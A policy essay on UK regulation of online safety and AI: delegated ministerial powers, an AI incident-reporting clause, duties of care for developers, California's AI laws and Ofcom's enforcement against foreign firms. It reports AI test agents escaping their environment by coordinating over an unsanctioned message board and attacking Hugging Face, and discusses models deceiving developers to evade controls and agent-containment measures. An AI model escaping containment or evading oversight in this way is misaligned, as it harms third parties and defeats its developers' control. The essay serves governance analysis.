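Ministers soon had a use for section 214A. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act became law at the end of April 2026, the government's consultation on children's online safety closed on 26 May, and in June the technology secretary announced the ban on social media for under-16s. According to Stephenson Harwood, the new Act required a progress report before 29 July and regulations within 12 months of that report. The ban is planned to start in spring 2027, which would meet that deadline and be less than a year after the announcement. The Online Safety Act's children's duties, by comparison,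 took effect almost eight years after the Green Paper.

Peers had been pushing for a social media ban, and the government instead offered a power to impose restrictions, which Stephenson Harwood calls a "somewhat diluted" version of the ban. MPs and peers agreed to this power before the consultation had closed and before ministers had said which services or ages they would choose. When the regulations arrive, Parliament won't be able to amend them, for example to lower the age to 15 or remove the exemption for messaging services.

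The ban may turn out to be good policy, but it would be one of the biggest changes to the regime since 2023, and no MP or peer will have had the chance to amend it. Parliament did choose to set the deadline, and many members of the public commented on a range of options. But Parliament normally fixes flaws in particular clauses through amendments in committee.

### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

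The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules that have applied to essential services such as energy, water and health since 2018. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says twelve sector regulators enforce these rules. The bill extends them to data centres above a certain size, large and medium companies that run other organisations' IT, and companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances. It also requires regulated organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

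At first ministers didn't want the bill to mention AI. In a committee debate on 5 February 2026, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed an amendment to the clause on incident reporting. His amendment concerned new kinds of failure involving autonomous or adaptive AI systems, including failures caught before they did damage. The minister resisted it, arguing that the bill was technology-neutral.

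In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 12 October the government announced that it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks and work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). It tabled a new clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the clause was meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, with regulations and a consultation with industry to follow.

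Smith, writing on 24 October, said a much more ambitious clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. She also argued that if an energy company used an AI model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a "critical supplier", even if the model was open-weight. The Lords were due to debate the clause the following Monday, a week after ministers had tabled it, and Smith thought the debate would be the only real chance to scrutinise it.

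MPs debated the clause in late November, but the debate cleared up little. According to Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC, the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident it would cover, the minister said he might need to reply by letter. Miller's company, HelmGuard, monitors AI agents and would gain from stricter rules, but the minister's failure to give an example is still a bad sign.

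The wording that Miller quotes supports the ministers' description of when the power applies. It applies only after something has gone wrong involving an agent that people have stopped overseeing or controlling. This is narrower than a general power to inspect AI companies. The bill deals with essential services and their suppliers, so the power probably would not cover an agent that escaped inside a developer's own laboratory and harmed no regulated service.

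Smith has a better case on the clause's reach abroad. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the bill covers the organisations it lists if they serve the UK, wherever they are based. Regulators can also designate critical suppliers to essential services. The government's examples are companies that supply diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies. An American developer that sells an AI agent to a hospital is in much the same position. But a developer that publishes an open-weight model may never have dealt with the hospital that runs it, so Smith's claim about those developers seems overstated.

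The powers to test models and impose penalties are harder to judge because much depends on the regulations that will follow. Ministers can accurately describe the clause as a way to learn from incidents, but a later minister might use the regulations to demand much more from developers. The wording supports the ministers' account of what triggers the power and the critics' account of which companies it could reach, but not the claim that Britain is about to regulate frontier AI in general.

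The clause is also modest beside another proposal for the same bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out the Labour politician's proposal to let regulations give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an AI security or operational emergency. Ministers would learn about an incident under the government's clause, but Sobel's amendment would also let them stop the system that caused it.

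The clause was not yet law on 1 December, when 10 Downing Street announced that the government "will pass" the bill and would table another amendment committing it to review whether the rules should also cover government services.

### Speed against consent and stability

Speed is a clear reason to give ministers strong powers over AI rules. The Online Safety Act took 72 months to pass, while the regulations on cyberflashing took eleven weeks. AI systems can change a great deal in 72 months, so a statute that fixed every number and definition would be out of date before most of its duties began. Someone has to be able to update a compute threshold, for example, without waiting for another bill.

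Consent matters partly because rules can become unpopular. Bennett argued that the Online Safety Act has survived controversy because governments can say it came from public opinion, and that letting "the minister of the day" amend it puts this at risk. Companies will also test a law's legitimacy. The powers that ministers asked Parliament for in April 2026 would pass to later ministers, and six prime ministers have held office since the Green Paper. A minister who wanted to weaken the rules on AI-generated content could try to use the same powers.

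Developers also care about stability. Training a frontier model takes months, and a company that designs its safety testing around one set of rules may have to start again if a minister changes them at short notice. Smith blames regulation for delayed releases, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. But the UK has no frontier AI law, so something else must explain at least part of its 7 percent, and the EU's figure is only four points higher despite its AI Act. Unpredictable rules could still make companies more cautious about releasing models in Britain.

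A power to change a number or add to a list causes few of these problems, because companies can see in advance what might change. The objections are much stronger when ministers can create duties or decide what kinds of company the law covers. Catherine Allen, who runs an immersive technology consultancy, described the Act to Yan as a house whose furniture can come later. Most of the 2023 powers let ministers change details within the Act's structure, while the 2026 powers let them add to the structure itself.

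### What the usual safeguards would have changed

Parliament has several standard ways to limit ministers' powers, and they would have made very different amounts of difference here.

The most common is the affirmative procedure, under which regulations can't take effect until both Houses have voted for them. But the House of Commons last rejected a set of regulations in 1979, and critics of the April powers objected specifically to voting on a finished text. A stricter version, the super-affirmative procedure, would have answered that complaint better. Under the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, ministers using it must lay a draft for 60 days and consider what committees and members say about it before asking for the final vote. MPs could have pressed ministers to change the age limit or the exemption for messaging before having to accept or reject the whole ban. Even with an extra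 60 days, the cyberflashing regulations would have taken less than five months.

Duties to consult are the next most useful, as long as the consultation covers the actual text of the regulations. The government promised to consult industry after Parliament had agreed to the AI clause in the cyber bill. A statutory duty, unlike a promise, would bind the next minister, and a court could quash regulations made in breach of it.

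But ministers may also be able to change the safeguards. The cyber bill contained a power for the Secretary of State to use regulations to change the consultation and parliamentary scrutiny required for a code of practice under the bill. Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing this power in a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain a provision. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026) records that he was responding to the Lords committee that examines such powers. A minister with this power could shorten the consultation on a code that companies or campaigners were likely to oppose. Any AI law should prevent ministers from using their powers to change the consultation duties meant to control those powers.

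Criteria in the Act would have made the biggest difference to the cyber clause. Smith and the government disagree mainly about which developers ministers could investigate and what they could demand. Parliament could have settled most of this in a few lines by limiting the power to developers that supply a regulated service and listing the information they must hand over. Applying the tests for new priority offences (how common, likely and severe the harm is) to section 216A would have given companies and courts a standard to hold ministers to. Criteria would do little to prevent bad judgement, since courts usually let ministers decide whether a harm is severe enough, but ministers would at least have to produce evidence.

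Expiry dates are the safeguard that best fits a fast-moving technology. If section 216A had been set to lapse after two years, ministers could still have closed the chatbot gap quickly by regulations, but they would then have had to bring Parliament a bill on chatbots that also covered the lawful but harmful behaviour that Woods says the current power misses. The time limit in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act has the opposite effect, because it pushes ministers to use their power within a year.

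Parliament can also put an expiry date on the regulations themselves. During the pandemic, ministers brought lockdown rules into force immediately, and the rules lapsed unless both Houses approved them within 28 days. The same arrangement would suit an AI emergency, such as a newly released model found to help people break into hospital networks. The minister could act that day, and Parliament would decide within a month whether to keep the rule.

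Expiry dates also leave companies unsure what will replace a rule, and a busy Parliament may renew a power without looking at it closely. A permanent statute would be better for the main duties in an AI law, because developers need to plan around them for years.

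## Can the Act's duty of care be applied to AI developers?

A duty of care is an obvious candidate for the main duty in a permanent AI statute. Britain has used one in workplaces since 1974, and the Online Safety Act contains several duties with that name. But these differ greatly from the single duty that the Act's designers proposed, which suits AI developers better. Even that single duty would work well only while a developer keeps control of its model.

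### From workplaces to platforms

*Internet Harm Reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) proposed that social media platforms should have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. It took this approach from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which sets the result employers must achieve and mostly leaves them to decide how. Section 2 requires every employer, whether a bakery or a chemical plant, to protect the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 gives the same employers a similar duty to other people their business might endanger, such as neighbours.

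*Online harm reduction* (2019) explains how courts read "reasonably practicable". A company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. An employer does not break the law by failing to guard against a danger that nobody knew about. For very great risks, Parliament goes beyond the general duty and, for example, requires companies that store explosives to have a licence.

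Under the 1974 Act, inspectors can order a company to stop using a dangerous machine before it hurts anyone. If the company is prosecuted, section 40 requires it to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. By contrast, someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the company's carelessness caused their injury.

Woods and Perrin adapted both sentences for platforms. An operator would have to keep its users free from harm arising from the service, so far as was reasonably practicable. It would owe a weaker duty to people who didn't use the service, such as a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her on a site she never joined. Parliament would give the regulator a list of harms to concentrate on, including economic and emotional harm, but the regulator could go beyond the list. Using a method from pollution control, the regulator would then agree on a test for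 the harm, run it, make the company invest in reducing the measured harm, and test again.

In December 2019, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2019) turned the proposal into Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*. The notes to the bill describe it as short and simple, and as an alternative to creating everything from scratch.

### How one duty became many

The Online Safety Act Network's *Response to the Australian Government’s Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act* describes the Woods and Perrin proposal as the framework for the UK's Act. This is only partly right, because Parliament kept the proposal's risk assessments, proportionate measures and independent regulator but not its general duty to protect people from foreseeable harm.

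Part 3 of the Act instead contains many smaller duties, and the strongest depend on lists. Schedules 5 to 7 name the priority offences, and other sections name the kinds of content that platforms must keep from children, including pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. As Damian Collins told the Communications and Digital Committee, the duty of care "rested on a series of priority legal offences".

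Suppose a platform learns from its own research that its late-night notifications are making many adult users ill from lack of sleep. The duty that Woods and Perrin proposed would require the platform to fix this if it reasonably could. The Act probably doesn't require it to do anything, because no illegal content is involved and the people affected are adults.

Ministers had reasons for replacing the general duty with specific ones. Specific duties tell a company more about what it must do, and a general duty to protect adults from harm would have made the dispute over lawful speech even harder to settle. Ministers also resisted bringing the general duty back. *Safety by Design*, an explainer by the Online Safety Act Network, reports that when they added the opening clause on safety by design in July 2023, the minister assured Parliament that it "does not introduce any new concepts". The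 Molly Rose Foundation (2026) has since called for a new Act with a "systemic, outcome-focused" duty of care, which is close to what Woods and Perrin originally suggested.

Sir Jeremy Wright chose a duty of care because he expected any list of rules to go out of date quickly, and he told the committee that the Act's structure would "survive the test of time". The Act combines a broad duty with the kind of lists he warned about, and he was right about the lists. Ministers have already had to extend the list of priority offences twice, and the definitions of services missed most chatbots, while the broad wording of section 10 has not needed to change.

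### What the duty depends on

Woods and Perrin don't set out conditions for a duty of care to work, but their model relies on at least five:

- A company controls the thing that creates the danger.
- The company and the regulator can describe the harm they want to prevent.
- Someone has evidence of how likely the harm is and what makes it worse.
- The regulator can check that the company's precautions exist and that they work.
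- If the precautions fail, the company has time to correct them before the harm becomes severe or permanent.

A workshop with an unguarded saw meets all of these. Social media meets them fairly well. Woods told the Lords committee that companies control how their services present choices to users, so it is legitimate to hold them responsible for the effects. A platform can also change a feed that promotes self-harm videos, although some children will already have seen them. The evidence is weaker, since Ofcom's surveys could not show whether the children's duties had worked.

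AI developers do several quite different things, and the conditions apply to each of them differently.

| | Misuse of a hosted model | Agent outside its test environment | Model used only inside the company | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Strong | Strong until the agent gets out | Strong | Complete before release, almost none after |
| Describable harm | Mostly, using existing crimes | Mostly | Poor | Mostly, using existing crimes |
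| Evidence | Good for common misuse, poor for disasters | A few incidents | Mainly what the company collects | Tests before release |
| Checkable precautions | Yes, through testing | Yes, through inspection | Only with a right of access | Only before release |
| Time to correct | Usually | Days at most | Usually, if the company notices | None |

A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, and people reach it through the internet. Misuse of a hosted model is the closest match to misuse of social media. If someone asks a chatbot to write software that steals passwords, the developer can train the model to refuse, check conversations for signs of crime, ban the user or withdraw the model. Stealing passwords is already a crime, so an AI law could use the existing definition.

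The developer also collects evidence as people use the model. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Lord Booth-Smith, who handles policy for Anthropic in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told MPs the company was "learning a lot as we go". He was defending the company's safety processes, but his remark also suggests that any assessment written before release will be incomplete. A duty would have to continue for as long as people can use the model.

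Many people use a hosted model through another company's product, so a law also has to decide who owes the duty. In a January 2026 exchange about children's safety, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered a question about a duty of care for generative AI companies by saying that the UK regulates AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That approach puts most of the responsibility on whoever deploys the system.

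Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that regulation should apply to the companies that build models. To make models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round their safeguards), a regulator could ask these few companies once, or ask thousands of intermediaries that lack the expertise and means to fix the models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed that responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent harm, and complained that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the firms that deploy their systems.

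Ritchie is right about safeguards inside the model. But a hospital that connects a chatbot to its patient records creates a danger that the developer may not know about, and only the hospital can disconnect the chatbot. The 1974 Act gives separate duties to the manufacturer of a machine and the employer who uses it, and an AI law could do the same for developers and the organisations that use their models.

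The Online Safety Act offers less help with an agent that acts outside its test environment. In a September letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had got round the limits of their test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. She asked which reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

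A duty to protect a service's users would not have helped Hugging Face. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a much better model, because it protects people outside a business from dangers created by how it operates. OpenAI had the relevant control, since it chose how many agents to run, what they could connect to and who monitored them. Other developers now know about the danger, so they could not argue in their defence that it was unknown. Timing is the weak point, because the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident.

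Any law based on services would miss a model that is never released outside the company, whereas a workplace duty covers a factory whether or not it has customers. This gap matters because companies increasingly use their models to build new ones. The Prime Minister read MPs part of a letter in which AISI said it believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*).

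Existing safety decisions tend to be about release. OpenAI told MPs that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough on alignment, which means making a model act as its developers intend. But deciding not to release a model doesn't settle whether staff can keep using it. A general duty would cover both decisions, though it would be hard to define what the duty should prevent. Model theft is much easier to describe than the point at which a company relies so heavily on AI systems to do its research that its staff no longer understand the work. The regulator would also need a right to inspect companies on site, since people outside a company would not be the first to see a problem.

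The duty works worst for open-weight releases, because the developer loses control of a model once its weights are published. Anyone who downloads the model can remove many of its safeguards through further training. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers in particular are producing more of these models, which are easy to adopt.

In this case, reasonable care comes down to deciding whether to publish the weights. A careful developer would remove the safeguards itself, test what the model can then do, and keep the weights private if the result was dangerous enough. A law requiring the developer to get a regulator's agreement first would be much closer to the licence for explosives than to a general duty of care. It would also delay researchers and small companies that depend on open models, so it would make sense only for the few models near the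 frontier.

### A sample duty for testing agents

The agent case is a good one for which to write a duty, because a serious incident has already happened and people can agree on what went wrong. Based on section 3 of the 1974 Act, it might read:

> A developer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that no AI agent it trains or tests reaches a computer system outside the environment it has set aside for that work, and that if one does, no one outside the company is harmed.

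The developer would have to assess the risk before each new kind of test, act on the findings, and tell the regulator within a fixed time if an agent escaped. If a company planned to run 1,000 copies of a new model on hacking exercises, its assessment might look like the following invented example.

| Question | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| What could the agents do if they got out? | The previous model broke into one practice network in five without human help. The new one will probably do better. |
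| How could they get out? | The server that downloads software for the exercises has an internet connection. Agents also share storage, which they could use to coordinate. |
| Whom could they harm? | Any organisation whose systems they can reach from that server. |
| How likely is it? | The monitoring system blocked two attempts in 2,000 earlier runs. |
| What will the company do about it? | Copy the software in advance and disconnect the server. Give each agent its own storage. Start with 50 agents. |
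| How will it notice and stop an escape? | A separate system watches all traffic, and someone on duty can shut down every agent within ten minutes. |
| What risk remains? | An unknown flaw in the software that separates agents from the network. A named director accepts this risk in writing. |

The risk that at least one agent escapes depends heavily on the number of agents. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one escape would be about 0.5 percent with 50 agents and about 9.5 percent with 1,000 (1 − 0.9999^1000). Agents that cooperate, as OpenAI's did, are not independent, so the company should not take much comfort from the 0.5 percent figure.

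An inspector could check most of this without understanding how the model works, by seeing whether the company had disconnected the server or by staging an escape and timing the response. If an agent escaped through a server left connected to save two days' work, the company would struggle to argue that disconnecting it was not reasonably practicable.

The sample duty is easy to enforce mainly because it is narrow. For example, it would not cover an agent that stayed in its environment but tampered with the company's own safety research. Parliament would have to describe that harm separately or rely on a broader but vaguer duty.

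### Who decides what is reasonable?

The main argument for extending the duty to AI is that developers know the most about their systems. A regulator that writes detailed rules will usually lag behind companies, whereas a general duty makes companies act on what they know. But developers also have the most to lose from admitting a risk. The Society for Computers and Law (SCL) reports that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, while the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge their own systems against them. Former employees described commercial pressures and contractual restrictions that can discourage staff from raising concerns. A general duty would therefore depend on protection for those staff and on independent tests. Otherwise, the regulator would seldom learn of a breach.

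Supporters can also point to how long the 1974 Act has lasted. Woods and Perrin cite an official review that found no case for radical change, and say that respondents overwhelmingly supported the "reasonably practicable" test. Under that test, a duty to contain agents would become stricter as containment methods improved, without any amendment. The Online Safety Act's record is less encouraging, because Ofcom put most of its effort into the measures that Parliament had named. An AI law would also lack the history behind the 1974 Act, which passed after inspectors and judges had spent generations working out what care meant in factories and mines.

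The most serious objection is that there is no agreed measure of reasonable care for frontier AI. Rough (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Applying the gross disproportion test requires at least a rough estimate of how likely the risks are.

Suppose a safeguard would cost £5 million a year and remove the risk of a disaster that would cost £100 billion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is £10 million a year, and the developer should pay for the safeguard. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is £100,000 a year, the safeguard costs 50 times its benefit, and the developer has a decent argument for refusing. Experts could honestly disagree about the chance of disaster by more than the factor of 100 that separates these two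 cases.

The objection is much weaker for ordinary precautions, because no one needs an exact probability to decide that a hacking test should not have an open internet connection. Courts in other fields also manage without exact probabilities, often by comparing a company with its competitors, but all the competitors may be careless. In a well-known American case from 1932, a court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tug owners didn't supply them either. An AI law could tell courts explicitly that common practice is not always good enough.

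Critics also worry that companies will produce paperwork instead of safety. They can point to the optimistic risk ratings that platforms gave themselves under the Online Safety Act. AI companies could afford to produce much longer assessments. The best answer is to require companies to take precautions and to use the assessment to choose them. A health and safety inspector can stop a dangerous activity even if the paperwork is in order. If an AI regulator could only request documents, companies could probably satisfy it with good ones without making their systems safer.

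The duty of care is hardest to apply to disasters so rare that there is no record to learn from. Workplace safety improved partly because accidents were common enough to study. To be 95 percent confident that something goes wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts, a company needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and it cannot release a dangerous model that many times. Near misses help if companies have to report them. Woods and Perrin relied on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments can act on emerging evidence of harm before science is certain. Health and safety law goes further for the worst risks and makes operators of the most hazardous chemical sites explain their precautions to the regulator in advance. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon would likewise need more than the general duty.

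The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, thinks English common law is flexible enough to handle harm from AI, and that developers could be liable where they have created a "source of danger", according to Mondaq's *AI Liability*. Some lawyers might therefore ask why a new duty is necessary. But the Taskforce also expects the standard of care to depend heavily on the facts of each case, and proving what caused the harm to be a central issue. Compensation after the event is useful to a company that loses money because of a faulty AI tool, but it is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm could be a mass attack, and the threat of damages would hardly matter to a developer that could never pay them.

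### What California tried

In 2024, both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of care on developers of frontier AI. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. They would also have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down.

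Earlier versions of California's SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. In August 2024 the legislature softened this to reasonable care and listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of developers with similarly powerful models. These factors were a practical answer to the complaint that nobody knows what reasonable care means, although they relied partly on comparison with other companies.

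Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. He argued that it would apply strict standards to the biggest models even when they performed basic functions, while smaller, more specialised models could be just as dangerous. OpenAI and Meta had opposed the bill. Anthropic had asked for changes and thought the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Because the bill never became law, no court has had to decide what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer.

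A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and contains no general duty of care. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

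Each company therefore writes much of its own standard, which became a problem in an early dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without the safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and acknowledged its wording was ambiguous. The dispute was about what OpenAI had meant in its own document, whereas under a duty of care it would have been about whether the release was safe enough.

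The public knows little about the incident reports because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until January 2027. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls can count in some circumstances. It is unclear whether the law would require a company to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. SB 1047's duty would probably have done little about that attack either, because the damage was far below $500 million.

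SB 53 is easier to comply with than a duty of care and much easier to pass. It also covers models that companies use only internally, which the Online Safety Act's approach would miss. But it punishes companies for breaking their promises or hiding information, so a company can lower its risk of punishment by promising less. The two approaches can work together. A British court could compare published frameworks when deciding what a careful developer does, and incident reports would slowly build the missing record of rare harms.

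### The committee's duty to prevent harm

*Guardrails for growth*, a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists five approaches that may be necessary, including "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm". The others are targeted rules for known risks, digital rights with remedies, criminal offences for misusing AI, and an international convention. The committee thinks none of the five is sufficient alone.

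That brief description has no limit such as "so far as is reasonably practicable". Taken literally, it would make a developer responsible for every fraudulent email that its model helped to write, and no company could comply. Woods and Perrin said that a duty of care does not require absolute protection from harm. Ministers would have to add a similar limit, and developers would lobby hard over the wording.

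Several of the committee's other proposals would create conditions the duty needs. It wants ministers, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, which would help define the harms. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access, so that their precautions could be checked. According to SCL, a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, and the safeguards would apply during development as well as after deployment. They would therefore cover agents in testing and models that never leave the company.

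For open-weight models, the committee's duty would have to rely on its proposed powers to delay or prohibit deployment. A single wording is also unlikely to cover both an escaped agent and a biological weapon. Parliament could make a duty to contain agents enforceable soon after a bill passed, because a breach is fairly easy to recognise, while a duty about weapons would have to wait until ministers had decided how much risk was too much.

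The government has not proposed a duty of care like the Act's for AI developers. LBC lists four areas on which Burnham wants international agreement, including prompt reporting of incidents and independent expert checks on how developers manage risk. Both are closer to California's disclosure law than to a duty to prevent harm.

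## Can a UK regulator enforce such a law against foreign companies?

A UK regulator can enforce a law against a foreign company that has money, staff or customers in Britain that it doesn't want to lose. It can do little against other companies except cut off British users' access. By October 2026 Ofcom had fined 11 companies under the Online Safety Act, and only two had paid. Several of the others blocked British users, which solves much of the problem with a pornography site but would help much less with a dangerous AI model.

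### How the Act reaches companies abroad

Ofcom must first establish that a service has a sufficient link with the UK, which is usually easy. It decided that the Act covered 4chan, a message board run by a company registered in Delaware, because about 7 percent of the site's visitors were in the UK. That is roughly 1.4 million people a month, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026). Enforcement is harder because most of the later steps depend on courts and other companies.

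| Ofcom's step | Whose help it needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information or impose a fine | Nobody's | The company ignores it |
| Collect a fine from a company with UK assets | A UK court, then bailiffs | Little, once any appeal has failed |
| Collect a fine from a company without UK assets | Usually a foreign court, and often police and private specialists abroad | Hidden owners, or a court that won't recognise the British judgment |
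| Cut off payments and advertising | A UK court, then the payment and advertising firms | The company ends the breach first |
| Block the site | A UK court, then internet providers or app stores | The same, plus copies of the site and VPNs, which disguise a user's location |

The last two steps are known as business disruption measures. In a letter to the Communications and Digital Committee on 6 October 2026, Ofcom's Oliver Griffiths listed their limits. Ofcom can apply for an order only while a breach continues. A site can therefore avoid an order by blocking UK users, and could later let them back in. An unpaid fine is not enough to justify an order. Interim orders are meant for urgent cases, but in practice they need about as much evidence as full ones.

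Griffiths suggested that Parliament remove the first two limits, lower the test for interim orders and make clear that one order can cover copies of a site that appear later. He warned that the process would still be slow because it runs through a court, and raised the idea of letting Ofcom order temporary action itself in urgent cases. An AI regulator would need that power even more. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days, which is probably less time than a regulator would need to prepare a court case.

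### What the fined companies did

Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told MPs on 20 October 2026 that Ofcom had opened 41 investigations and closed more than half of them, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. Of the nine companies that had not paid their fines, one was appealing and another still had time to pay. Two of the nine, both pornography companies, had since introduced effective age checks, four had blocked UK users, and three were still available in Britain without having dealt with the risks.

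According to Griffiths's letter, Ofcom had issued 31 separate fines to the 11 companies, worth over £7 million in total, and had collected £135,000, or less than 2 percent. He said much of the early enforcement had focused on small services that pose particular risks, and that the vast majority of these are overseas. Ofcom expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, partly because they usually have assets in the UK.

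Later in October, Dawes said that nine of the 11 companies had either introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or left the UK, as LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines* reported. That would leave two holdouts instead of three, so one company may have changed its position. Ofcom has since fined four more pornography providers a total of £875,000. All four now block UK users, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*, and two face further penalties of £200 a day until they answer Ofcom's information requests.

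### 4chan in the American courts

Ofcom began emailing 4chan demands for information in spring 2025 and fined it £20,000 that October for not answering, the first fine under the Act. By then 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They argued that the emails had no legal effect because Ofcom had bypassed a US-UK treaty, and that the Act violated their constitutional rights, including free speech. Ofcom carried on and fined 4chan another £520,000 in 2026 over its age checks, risk assessment and terms of service.

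On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit. He ruled that Ofcom has foreign sovereign immunity, which generally prevents people from suing foreign states in American courts (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator* quotes the judge's view that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield to protect themselves".

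The forums may have more success resisting enforcement of a British judgment. Contreras noted that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any such judgment in the United States, because the forums have no operations anywhere else. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and in 1995 one refused to enforce a British judgment for that reason. He added that American courts don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penal judgments even when there is no constitutional problem.

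4chan's lawyer quoted these remarks in a triumphant blog post, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne is not neutral, and the remarks were not part of the ruling, since Contreras didn't decide whether the constitutional claims were correct. But Byrne is probably right that Ofcom will never collect the money. Dawes came close to agreeing when she told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money".

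Ofcom could still ask a British court to have 4chan blocked, and the requirement for a continuing breach would not protect a site that openly refuses to comply. Byrne says his client has already accepted the risk of being blocked. He also says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them his clients, refused. If that count is right, few American platforms have openly defied Ofcom.

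An AI regulator would face the same problem with fines. A fine for failing to contain AI agents has little to do with free speech, but an American court could still refuse to enforce it because it is a foreign penalty.

The largest platforms have instead fought Ofcom in Britain, where they have more to lose. On 30 October 2026 the Divisional Court rejected challenges by Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok to Ofcom's demands for information. The judges held that Ofcom decides what information it needs, as long as its decision is rational. A company that objects to the burden of a demand must prove the extra cost of complying with it, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). The ruling is a more useful precedent for AI than the 4chan case, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have offices in London.

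### Pressure from Washington

The day before the 4chan ruling, American diplomats called British officials to a private meeting at the US embassy and criticised the Act and the planned social media ban for under-16s, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Reprimanded Over Social Media Laws By US Diplomats* (2026).

Some members of Congress want to go further with the proposed GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, which together would stop American courts from enforcing foreign orders about speech and let Americans sue foreign regulators. Inserra (2026) argues for the first bill in *The GRANITE Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A right to sue would remove the immunity on which Ofcom won its case against 4chan. Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

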